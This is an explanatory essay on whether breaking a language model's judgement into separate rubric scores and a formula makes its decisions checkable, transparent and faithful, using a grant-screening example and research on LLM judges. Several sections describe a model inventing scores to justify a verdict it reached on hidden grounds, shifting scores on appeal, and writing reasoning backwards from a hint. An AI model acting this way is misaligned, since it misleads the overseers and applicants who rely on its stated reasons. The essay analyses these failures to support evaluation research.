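# Does splitting a language model's judgement into separate numerical signals make its decisions verifiable and transparent?

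## How a model's judgement is split into separate numbers

A large language model continues a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It uses the same process to answer when a user asks whether a summary is accurate or a grant proposal deserves funding. Researchers call a model used to make such judgements an LLM judge. In the simplest setup, the judge gives one overall verdict, called a holistic judgement.

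Many developers now ask for separate numbers for aspects such as relevance, risk or correctness, sometimes from several model calls with different assigned roles, and then combine the numbers into a decision. Advocates argue that people outside the system can then inspect the decision by checking each step and removing a step to see what it contributed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the method as turning holistic judgements into "verifiable dimensions". The claim covers whether others can check a step, whether they can follow it, and whether the numbers reflect what actually produced the decision. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

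A signal is a single number that a model gives on one named aspect of a case. A module is a model call with its own prompt and role, and it produces one signal or one intermediate result. The combining rule turns the signals into a decision, and it can be a fixed formula or another model call. Developers usually write down what to assess in a rubric, where each item is called a criterion. Some criteria call for a grade on a scale, and others for a yes-or-no answer about whether something is true of the text.

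### A grant proposal as an example

Suppose that a funder has a model screen proposals for feasibility F, novelty N and risk R, each from 0 to 1. The combining rule is

S = 0.5F + 0.3N + 0.2(1 − R),

and the funder accepts a proposal if S is at least 0.6. Risk enters as 1 − R so that a riskier proposal scores lower. A proposal with F = 0.8, N = 0.5 and R = 0.6 gets 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.63, and the funder accepts it. The margin is thin. With the other two numbers unchanged, the funder would turn the proposal down if F fell below 0.74, if N fell below 0.4, or if R rose above 0.75.

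These numbers are invented, but the setting is realistic. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that the Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models for triage. Two human experts briefly review the proposals with the lowest model scores, and La Caixa rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts also find it weak. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 recent British applications. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The reviewers' correlation with one another was only 0.24.

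### Where a single number comes from

Much current practice follows the method in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which grades machine-written summaries and dialogue without a reference text. The prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model first writes a list of evaluation steps, which are added to the prompt along with the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a blank after the word "Coherence", and the next token the model generates is the score.

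One digit, often 3, tended to dominate the models' scores, and the models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied each possible score by the probability that the model gave it and added the results. If a model puts a probability of 0.1 on a 3, 0.6 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 5, the final score is 4.2. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, so they ran the prompt 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. On a standard set of news summaries, the resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, higher than any earlier automatic measure they compared.

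Anyone with the same model and prompt can reproduce the 0.8 for feasibility, give or take some random variation, but they can't tell from the number why the model put its probability on those digits.

By 2025, the number of criteria had grown. Chen and colleagues count 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, written by 262 physicians, in HealthBench, a test covering 5,000 medical conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then moved rubrics from testing into training. A judge scored a model's answers against a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and the score served as the training reward. Another language model wrote those rubrics from reference answers. In such pipelines, people no longer write each criterion or assign each score, and the survey describes 2026 systems in which a model revises its own rubric as it learns.

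These systems differ in how many model calls produce the signals and what turns those signals into a decision. Most use one of three designs.

### One call returns the scores and the verdict

In the first design, the funder sends the proposal once and asks for feasibility, novelty and risk scores and a decision. The model returns all four in one reply, such as 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and "fund". Sandström and Thelwall used a similar prompt on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. They asked for a report ending in scores from 0 to 4 for the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence, and they described every level in the prompt. They did not ask for a funding decision.

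An outsider sees one prompt and one reply. If the funder has published the formula, the outsider can calculate 0.63 and confirm that the verdict agrees with it. This is only weak evidence that the model based its verdict on the scores, because the reply would look the same if the model had formed an overall impression first and then written scores to fit. The model also writes the scores one after another in the same text, so the 0.8 for feasibility can affect the novelty score that follows.

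Some systems have the model score all the criteria in one call but don't let it make the decision. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), the judge receives an answer and all the criteria for the task in one request, and returns a score with a short reason for each criterion. The stated reason for using one request is that the judge sees the complete answer whenever it scores a criterion. The scores are then combined using fixed weights. For example, two desirable properties with weights of 10 and 5 and scores of 4 and 2 add 50 points, and an undesirable property with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 subtracts 30.

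A judge can read a whole rubric in its prompt and still return a single rating, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with two judges, and derives each judge's rating and a measure of its confidence from token probabilities. An outsider can see which criteria the judge was told to consider, but gets no result for any single criterion.

### Separate calls return scores, and another call decides

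Here the funder runs three modules. Each receives the proposal and one assignment and returns one number. A fourth call receives the three numbers, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and writes a decision.

The record now holds four prompts and four replies, and an outsider with access to the model can rerun any of the calls separately. They can also change the risk score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, and rerun the fourth call to see whether the decision changes. But no fixed rule turns the scores into a decision, so risk may count heavily in one case and not at all in the next. Two proposals with identical scores can get different decisions, particularly if the fourth prompt also includes the proposals themselves.

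Developers can limit that freedom. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a primary judge to score an agent's work. Fixed rules pick out suspicious cases, such as a positive score for an empty output, and send them to a second judge from a different model family. The second judge receives the task, the record of what the agent did, the rubric, and the first judge's score and reasons. It can only leave the score alone or set it to zero. In the grant example, this would be a reviewer who could veto the 0.63 but not change it to 0.58. An outsider still cannot predict when the second judge will veto a score, but knows that a veto always sets the score to zero.

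### Separate calls return scores, and a formula decides

In the third design, the same three modules return the same three numbers, and a line of code computes S from them. Anyone with the numbers can recompute S by hand.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that by default sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, to keep judgements on one criterion from influencing another. A rubric with 10 criteria and a panel of three judges therefore needs 30 calls. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge must answer "met", "not met" or "cannot tell" and add a short explanation. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, including negative weights for faults, divided by the total of the positive weights and limited to between 0 and 1. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not replace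 human review.

Simple rules for combining scores are common. OpenAI's *Graders* guide documents a service, now being phased out, that returns grades from 0 to 1. OpenAI gives an example in which the developer adds half of one grade to half of another. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems for caregivers, also uses weighted scores, but certain failures cause a system to fail the test however well it does elsewhere.

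An advantage of a written formula is that readers can find its defects. For example, published accounts of the HealthBench calculation differ on one step. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the score for a single conversation fall below zero, while *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits every score to between 0 and 1. Two conversations that score −0.4 and 0.6 average 0.1 if the negative score stands and 0.3 if it becomes zero.

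The same applies to a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation, in which a high score on an easy criterion makes up for failure on an important one in a weighted sum. Under the grant rule, a proposal with F = 1, R = 0.5 and no novelty (N = 0) scores exactly 0.6, and the funder accepts it. If the funder dislikes that result, it can add a minimum for N, and everyone can see the change.

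The weights are easier to misread. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still contribute unequally, because a judge's scores for good and bad work are further apart on some criteria than on others. Suppose all proposals score between 0.7 and 0.8 for feasibility but between 0.1 and 0.9 for novelty. Feasibility can then move S by at most 0.05 and novelty by 0.24, even though feasibility has the larger weight. Models sometimes score within a narrow range. In a study by Thelwall and colleagues, the best model's scores on one set of 524 British engineering and physical science proposals had a standard deviation of 0.29, against 0.82 for the human reviewers.

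The formula also doesn't show where the 0.8 came from. It makes the last step checkable, but the three model calls are no easier to check than before. It doesn't always perform better, either. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, and got their best training results when they let the judge do the combining.

### Two systems built for inspection

In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) make the most developed case for splitting a model's judgement into separate numbers. They object that a model asked about a complicated problem gives a plausible answer without showing how it got there. They instead make the model work through an established method and keep every intermediate result. One of the methods is Frederic Vester's Sensitivity Model, which maps how the factors in a system affect each other.

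The pipeline's first module turns the user's question into a structured description with at least five stakeholders. A second module proposes three to five factors for each stakeholder, and a third merges duplicates. For every ordered pair of factors, a scoring module then returns the strength of the influence (0 to 3) and its direction (plus or minus). Ordinary code adds up how strongly each factor acts on the others and how strongly they act on it. A factor above average on both totals is "critical", one above average only in acting on others is "active", one above average only in being acted on is "reactive", and the rest are "buffering". An interpretation module generates a recommendation from these tables. Because a fixed rule assigns the roles and a model call produces the recommendation, the system combines the second and third designs.

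This process leaves a long record, so someone who doubts that fuel prices are a critical factor can look up the scores behind that classification. But for each of the 380 ordered pairs that twenty factors make, the scoring module returns only a digit and a sign, without a reason. Pehlke and Jansen say that they add a layer of process on top of the model and do not try to make its internal computations transparent.

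Pehlke and Jansen ran the pipeline 100 times on a question about shipping clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries and compared the output with a human study of the same problem. On average, the runs recovered 55.5% of the study's 26 factors, with a range from 23.1% to 80.8%. The pipeline gave matching factors the same role as the human analysts about 57% of the time. This is better than guessing among four roles, but the two analyses still often disagreed about what a factor does, even though both could be inspected. Pehlke and Jansen attribute this to the method, in which small changes in the influence scores can move a factor from one role to another.

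An LLM judge was more favourable, scoring the runs an average of 92.97 points out of 100 on a rubric of eight criteria and the human study 93. It awarded an average of 11.18 points out of 14 for scenario design, one of the criteria, even though the pipeline leaves out the scenario and simulation steps of Vester's method.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, apply the idea to security. Their system examines "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend what an AI agent can do. The judge scores five dangers from 0 to 3: how easily a user's text can hijack the skill (IFR), how sensitive its data are (DG), whether its actions are irreversible (AI), how far harm could spread (BR), and how much worse it gets in combination with other skills (CA). A formula converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 10:

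SARS = (2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) / 2.7.

A hypothetical skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages on request gets scores of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which combine to 7.2, a high risk. The system also reports a rating under CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The judge picks the categories for this rating, and a standard function computes the number from them. The judge produces the third output, a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, through its own synthesis.

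Hossain and colleagues keep the three outputs separate, which they argue "preserves auditability". A skill can look harmless as code and still be dangerous when an agent uses it, and a single figure would hide the difference. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, so that part is auditable. But the inputs to all three scores come from one judge using one prompt template. Hossain and colleagues present this as a merit because it keeps the signals consistent with each other. It also means that a single misreading of the skill can affect every score, so agreement among the scores is not independent confirmation. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. On a labelled set of 100 skills, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% with one model to 95% with another, under the same formula.

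The prompt template asks for the overall risk level near the top of the reply and the five danger scores further down, an order the finished report does not show. A model writes from beginning to end, so if it follows that order, it sets the overall level before it writes any of the scores that appear to support it.

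## Verifiable, transparent and faithful: three different claims

When a model writes scores to fit a verdict it has already reached, the arithmetic can be correct even though the scores are not the reasons for the verdict. People often use the terms verifiability, transparency and faithfulness together, but they mean different things. Verifiability is the degree to which someone else can check that a system carried out a step as stated and got the right result. Transparency is the degree to which a person can see and follow how inputs lead to the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or score reflects what produced the output.

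Advocates of split judgements tend to claim that they are verifiable, transparent and faithful all at once. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, have language models carry out an established method for choosing between options. Modules propose criteria, compare them in pairs to obtain weights, and score each option, and the option with the highest weighted sum wins. They credit the method with "a transparent and auditable reasoning process". The last module also writes an explanation of how each criterion contributed. The paper lists the winning option, the criteria, the weights and the question as inputs to this module, but not the option's scores. A reader can redo the weighted sum, but the explanation is also model output and needs its own check.

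### Three ways to verify a decision

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence in financial audits, distinguishes recalculating a figure, independently repeating a procedure, inspecting records, and getting written confirmation from an outside party. Auditors may also question a company's staff, but the answers alone are not enough to show that a control works.

The easiest check on the grant proposal with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 is to repeat the arithmetic, which gives 0.63 even if the three scores are meaningless.

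In a more demanding check, an outsider traces the inputs by finding the prompt, the proposal and the reply containing the 0.8, then running the call again. This would reveal that an employee had typed 0.8 instead of 0.6, but not that a model misjudges the proposal the same way every time.

It is hardest to check whether the inputs are true, meaning whether the proposal is as feasible as its score of 0.8 implies. This takes evidence from outside the system, such as assessments by specialists who haven't seen the score, or records of which funded projects succeeded. Asking the model to justify its score is more like an auditor questioning the company's staff. Running the model another 20 times doesn't help much either, because under the audit standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

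Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use "verification" only for this last check, whether an answer is correct. In their example, an AI says a maze has a way out and highlights the path. A person can confirm the answer by following the path, however the AI found it. Fok and Weld collected 29 results on people making decisions with AI advice. The explanation let people check the answer in only five of them, and those were the same five in which explanations clearly helped the person and the AI do better together than either did alone. They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone deciding a single case, though it may still matter for debugging a system or predicting how it will behave elsewhere.

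A feasibility score of 0.8 doesn't give a reader steps to follow to the answer, as a path through a maze does. A note that the budget leaves out the cost of a laboratory would come closer to doing so.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable when the result of a concrete query to the model determines whether it is true. "With a risk score of 0.8, the funder would have rejected the proposal" passes this test, because S can be recomputed with that score and comes to 0.59. "The model rated the proposal feasible because the team is experienced" is harder to verify. Someone can delete the team's CVs and see whether the score falls, but a drop would show only that the CVs affect the score, not that the model assessed experience.

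### What a person can follow

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure. For example, they can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution.

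The grant formula is easy to simulate, but a formula with hundreds of criteria would not be. Lipton points out that a large enough linear model or list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability is more doubtful, because Lipton requires the inputs to be interpretable, and a score labelled "feasibility" is interpretable only if it tracks feasibility. Weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. If the funder estimated its weights from past decisions, the weight on novelty would likewise depend on which other signals the funder included.

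The funder chose the grant formula's weights by hand, so there is no training procedure to understand. The language model that produces the scores was trained, and Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that such training will work on a new problem. Some later authors define algorithmic transparency differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, calls a model algorithmically transparent if its mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A language model with published weights would arguably qualify, since anyone can inspect any of its multiplications, even though no one could follow them all.

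*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the three senses in a hierarchy, in which a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The hierarchy applies to complete models, and only the last step of the grant system is simulatable.

### Faithful to the model or to the system

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can be either without being the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

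Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need one. Showing that an explanation is useful doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though the highlights never reflect how the system reached its answer.

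They also oppose treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, allow for simplification in another way. They study chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and call it faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified account that gets the important causes right. They set four conditions:

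- **Causal relevance:** changing a stated step should make a difference to the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer should actually depend on the stated reasoning.
- **Completeness:** the account should include every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning should meet accepted standards, such as those of logic. Barez and colleagues apply this less strictly, because a model can itself reason badly.

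*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For example, the three scores for feasibility, novelty and risk are incomplete if the applicant's university also affected the funding decision, but unfaithful if only the university mattered.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical test. If an explanation is faithful, someone who has read it should predict the model's answers to similar questions better than someone who has seen only the original answer. All such tests are indirect because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The paper adds that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

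Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) call a chain of reasoning "faithful" if the answer follows from it and "truthful" if it reflects the system's own beliefs. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes a system in which a separate solver selects a consistent set of the model's beliefs and bases the answer on that set. The explanation is faithful to how the whole system reached its answer, but the paper makes no claim about how the language model inside it works.

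In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates a problem into symbols and a solver works out the answer. This guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the translation is correct. A scoring formula offers a similar guarantee, because S is calculated from the three scores. But the guarantee doesn't cover the step from a long proposal to a score of 0.8, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Logic-LM's approach does not extend to open-ended reasoning that is hard to translate into symbols.

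### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models simple enough to serve as their own explanations, instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and users can't tell which cases those are.

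A second model could match every prediction of the first and still not faithfully explain how the first makes them. Rudin considers a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions using race. It would misdescribe the first model's calculation, which doesn't use race.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Another model adds or subtracts points for five facts about age and previous arrests. A total of 2 points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years of release.

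Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing. Researchers had made that claim about attention, a mechanism in neural networks that weights parts of the input, until experiments cast doubt on it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* objects that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and justify their decisions.

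The grant formula looks like one of Rudin's point scores, but a court clerk can find the inputs to Rudin's score by looking up a person's age and counting previous arrests, whereas the 0.8 for feasibility exists only because a model produced it. The system described in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to what Rudin recommends. Language models help design a medical checklist with one point per item, which clinicians then use without a language model. The grant system, by contrast, needs a model's opaque computation for every proposal.

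### Scores chosen to fit a verdict

Suppose the funder's model chooses "fund" because the applicant works at a famous university. It then produces scores that reach the threshold of 0.6. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 are enough, and so are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which give 0.61. The code computes S and accepts the proposal.

The arithmetic is correct, and an outsider can trace every score to the model's reply. The scores also affected the decision, because the code would have rejected the proposal if only the feasibility score had been lowered to 0.7. But the proposal's actual feasibility, novelty and risk were not why it succeeded.

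Independent experts might expose this by disagreeing with the scores. But if the proposal happens to deserve its scores, the experts might agree with them, and the decision would then pass all three kinds of verification even though its explanation is false. By Fok and Weld's reasoning, the false explanation matters little for this decision, since the funder has backed a proposal that meets its criteria. It does matter for the next applicant, who may have an equally good proposal but work at an unknown university.

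It also matters when someone appeals. Lipton argues that people can contest a decision only if its explanation makes claims they can show to be false, and the decision changes when they do. Suppose a rejected applicant proves that the risk score was too high. A model that picks scores to match its verdict could correct the risk score but lower the novelty score, keeping the applicant below 0.6.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model worked backwards from a hint. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included the value 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity found that it had started from the hint and produced the 0.8 to reach 4. People also justify decisions with reasons they didn't use. Lipton cites evidence that colleges have credited admissions decisions to qualities such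 as "leadership" when the real grounds were race or gender.

Someone could also produce a misleading explanation deliberately. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents an algorithm that searches for simple rules that closely match a model's decisions but appear fairer than it is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such an explanation can also fit decisions about people outside the group used to construct it. An organisation could therefore use it to justify later unfair decisions.

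*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain of steps does not show whether the model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterwards. Separate calls make it harder to adjust the scores to fit a verdict, because a module that scores only feasibility does not see the other scores. That module can still give a famous university a higher score.

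### Accurate scores that nobody can explain

Now suppose that the scores are accurate and that a fixed formula turns them into decisions. Of the funded projects with a feasibility score of 0.8, 80% finished as planned, and independent specialists agree with the scores for novelty and risk. But nobody, including the developers, can say how the model gets from the text of a proposal to a score of 0.8.

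This system passes all three kinds of verification, at least for the proposals it funds. People can also follow the formula, and its inputs mean what their names suggest. The explanation is faithful to the system but does not cover the model's reasoning. *CLQT* (2026), which tests AI agents that manage investments, similarly describes its own record of actions and stated reasons as "one layer above hidden cognition".

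In medicine, people still disagree about whether this is good enough. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the claims that it is likely to reduce accuracy and that putting it first may be a "lethal prejudice". In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) discusses how an expert system could justify a recommendation, which would require showing why the recommendation is reasonable given the field's principles and causal knowledge.

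The funder can't justify the 0.8 in this way and can only show that similar scores have usually been right. That record might satisfy an auditor, but it wouldn't tell an applicant what to improve. It is also weak evidence about proposals in a new field, because nobody knows which features of the text the model relied on or whether they indicate feasibility in that field.

### The argument in six premises

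Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, argues that models can estimate signals, but an explicit rule should choose the action. Sun accepts that the signals remain uncertain, but argues that separating them from the decision lets developers identify which part of a system has failed.

In one of Sun's experiments, a system scheduled meetings from requests that sometimes lacked details. When one detail was missing, a version that used LLaMA 3 succeeded in 75% of runs. In the main failures, one module correctly identified that the duration was missing, and the rule correctly chose to ask a question, but the module that wrote the question asked about something already known, such as the start time. After Sun restricted that module to asking about missing details, the success rate rose to 100%. The repair required no knowledge of how LLaMA computes its answers.

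Other advocates want to divide up the credit as well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) aims for an overall judgement that "decomposes additively into named, interpretable components". Taken together, the claims for split judgements rest on six premises:

1. **The decision follows from the signals.** In the grant system, the formula and the threshold determine the outcome, and no further model call can overrule them.
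2. **Each signal measures what it names.** The feasibility score tracks feasibility and not, for example, polished writing.
3. **The signals are distinct.** The novelty score does not just repeat the impression behind the feasibility score.
4. **Each module keeps to its job.** The risk module assesses risk and does not use its score to pass judgement on the whole proposal.
5. **Removing a signal shows its contribution.** If the funder drops novelty and some decisions change, the changes show what novelty was adding.
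6. **Outsiders can check each signal.** They have something to compare the 0.8 with, at a cost they can afford.

A stronger claim is that the signals show the computation behind the model's judgement. This would mean that the model reached its judgement by assessing feasibility, novelty and risk, and that the scores are the results of those assessments.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
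| Anyone can recompute the decision | The decision follows from the signals (1) |
| Outsiders can confirm that the decision rests on true assessments | Also, each signal measures what it names (2), and outsiders can check it (6) |
| A person can follow which considerations led to the decision | The decision follows from signals that measure what they name, are distinct and come from modules that keep to their jobs (1–4) |
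| Each named consideration gets its proper share of the credit | The same four premises, and removing a signal shows its contribution (1–5) |
| The scores show how the model reached its judgement | The stronger claim, which needs separate evidence about the model |

The six premises together do not establish the stronger claim, because a system could satisfy all of them with accurate scores that nobody can explain. The stronger claim can also be true when a signal is wrong, since a model might assess feasibility badly but report that assessment faithfully.

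Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from experiments on the model, such as changing its input or examining its internal activity, not just from asking it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from generating the explanation, and calls models' explanations of their own answers "questionably faithful".

Researchers still often rely on the stronger claim, that a model's written reasoning reflects its actual computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. A central claim depended on this assumption in 21.7% of all the papers and in 40% of the 35 papers on medical AI.

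## Whether the decision follows from the numbers

When code computes S and applies the threshold, the decision follows from the signals by construction. But the arithmetic gives no reason for the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, under which the proposal with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 passed with 0.63. Suppose that the funder cares more about risk and changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4:

S = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.55.

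The same scores now mean rejection. Both decisions follow from the numbers, and nothing in the proposal can settle which weights are right.

Some systems weight all criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that other systems get the weights from experts, which is costly, or from language models. One method of the second kind has several models compare the criteria two at a time, but doesn't check that the comparisons are consistent. A model could then rank feasibility above novelty, novelty above risk, and risk above feasibility. Even though the formula would be fixed, the weights would come from a model and would need checking, as the scores do.

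On average, the choice of weights may matter less than the grant example suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a judge's criterion scores fixed and changed only how they were weighted and combined. No method was consistently better, and one alternative weighting raised one judge's accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. This result is compatible with the grant example because new weights change only some decisions. A proposal with F = 0.9, N = 0.7 and R = 0.2, for instance, scores at least 0.7 under any weights that add up to 1. An applicant near the threshold still has good reason to ask where the weights came from.

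The formula doesn't have to be a weighted sum, either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes rules that give credit for a group of criteria only if the text meets all of them. Anyone can recompute the result as easily as with the grant formula, but such a rule can lead to different decisions.

### When the judge gives its own verdict

If a model call makes the decision, only an experiment can show whether the decision follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, propose a measure called schematic adherence, the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores can explain. They fit a regression:

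oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ.

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict on case i, and fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j. The β values are the weights that best reproduce the verdicts across all cases, and εᵢ is whatever they fail to reproduce. The share explained is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²,

where ôᵢ is the verdict the regression predicts and ō is the average verdict. A second version adds the squares of the scores and the products of each pair, in case the judge combines them in a less simple way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

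For example, suppose a judge uses a single criterion. Two answers score 2 on it and get overall verdicts of 1 and 3, and two others score 4 and get verdicts of 3 and 5. The regression predicts 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances from the average verdict of 3 add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. In a single reply, the judge rated the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave an overall verdict. The judge gave every rating on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

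| Judge | Explained by the simple regression | Explained by the better regression | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

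Someone who had all five of DeepSeek's scores, but not its verdict, could do little better than guess the average verdict.

The criterion scores also overlapped heavily, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. This overlap doesn't lower R², but it makes the individual weights unreliable. If correctness and completeness nearly always rise together, we can't tell from the data which of them moved the verdict. Conciseness overlapped less with the other criteria. Feuer and colleagues attribute this partly to the judges ignoring conciseness in their overall verdicts, which a reader couldn't tell from the five scores.

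The benchmark converts the verdicts into a rating for each model, similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. The criterion scores explain at least 99.8% of the variation in these ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the underlying inconsistency. Each rating pools hundreds of verdicts, so much of the variation in single verdicts cancels out, and the ranking can be stable even when individual decisions are erratic.

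### What low explained variance proves

A judge can base its verdicts on its scores and still have a low R². The judges were prompted to weight the criteria to suit each task, but the regression uses the same weights for every question. For example, a judge might go only by correctness on mathematics questions and only by style on poems. With equal numbers of each, and two scores that are unrelated and vary equally, R² would be only 0.5, even though every verdict follows exactly from a score.

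Reweighting explains less of the variation when the scores are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style, the same imaginary judge would have an R² of about 0.97, because it would hardly matter which score it used. If the reported correlations hold across individual answers, reweighting cannot account for most of DeepSeek's unexplained variation.

Rounding to whole steps on the coarse scale also adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. If a judge computed a weighted average perfectly and then rounded it, about 8% of the variation would be unexplained when the averages had a variance of 1, and about 25% when they had a variance of 0.25. Rounding could therefore explain much of the 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, but not figures near 90%.

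The software also recorded a tie whenever it could not find a rating in a reply. This happened for about 13% and 17% of DeepSeek's ratings in the two settings without reasoning, and for a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety ratings. It happened for only 0.06% of ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest schematic adherence. A false tie on a criterion weakens the measured relationship between that criterion and the verdict, however the judge reached its decision.

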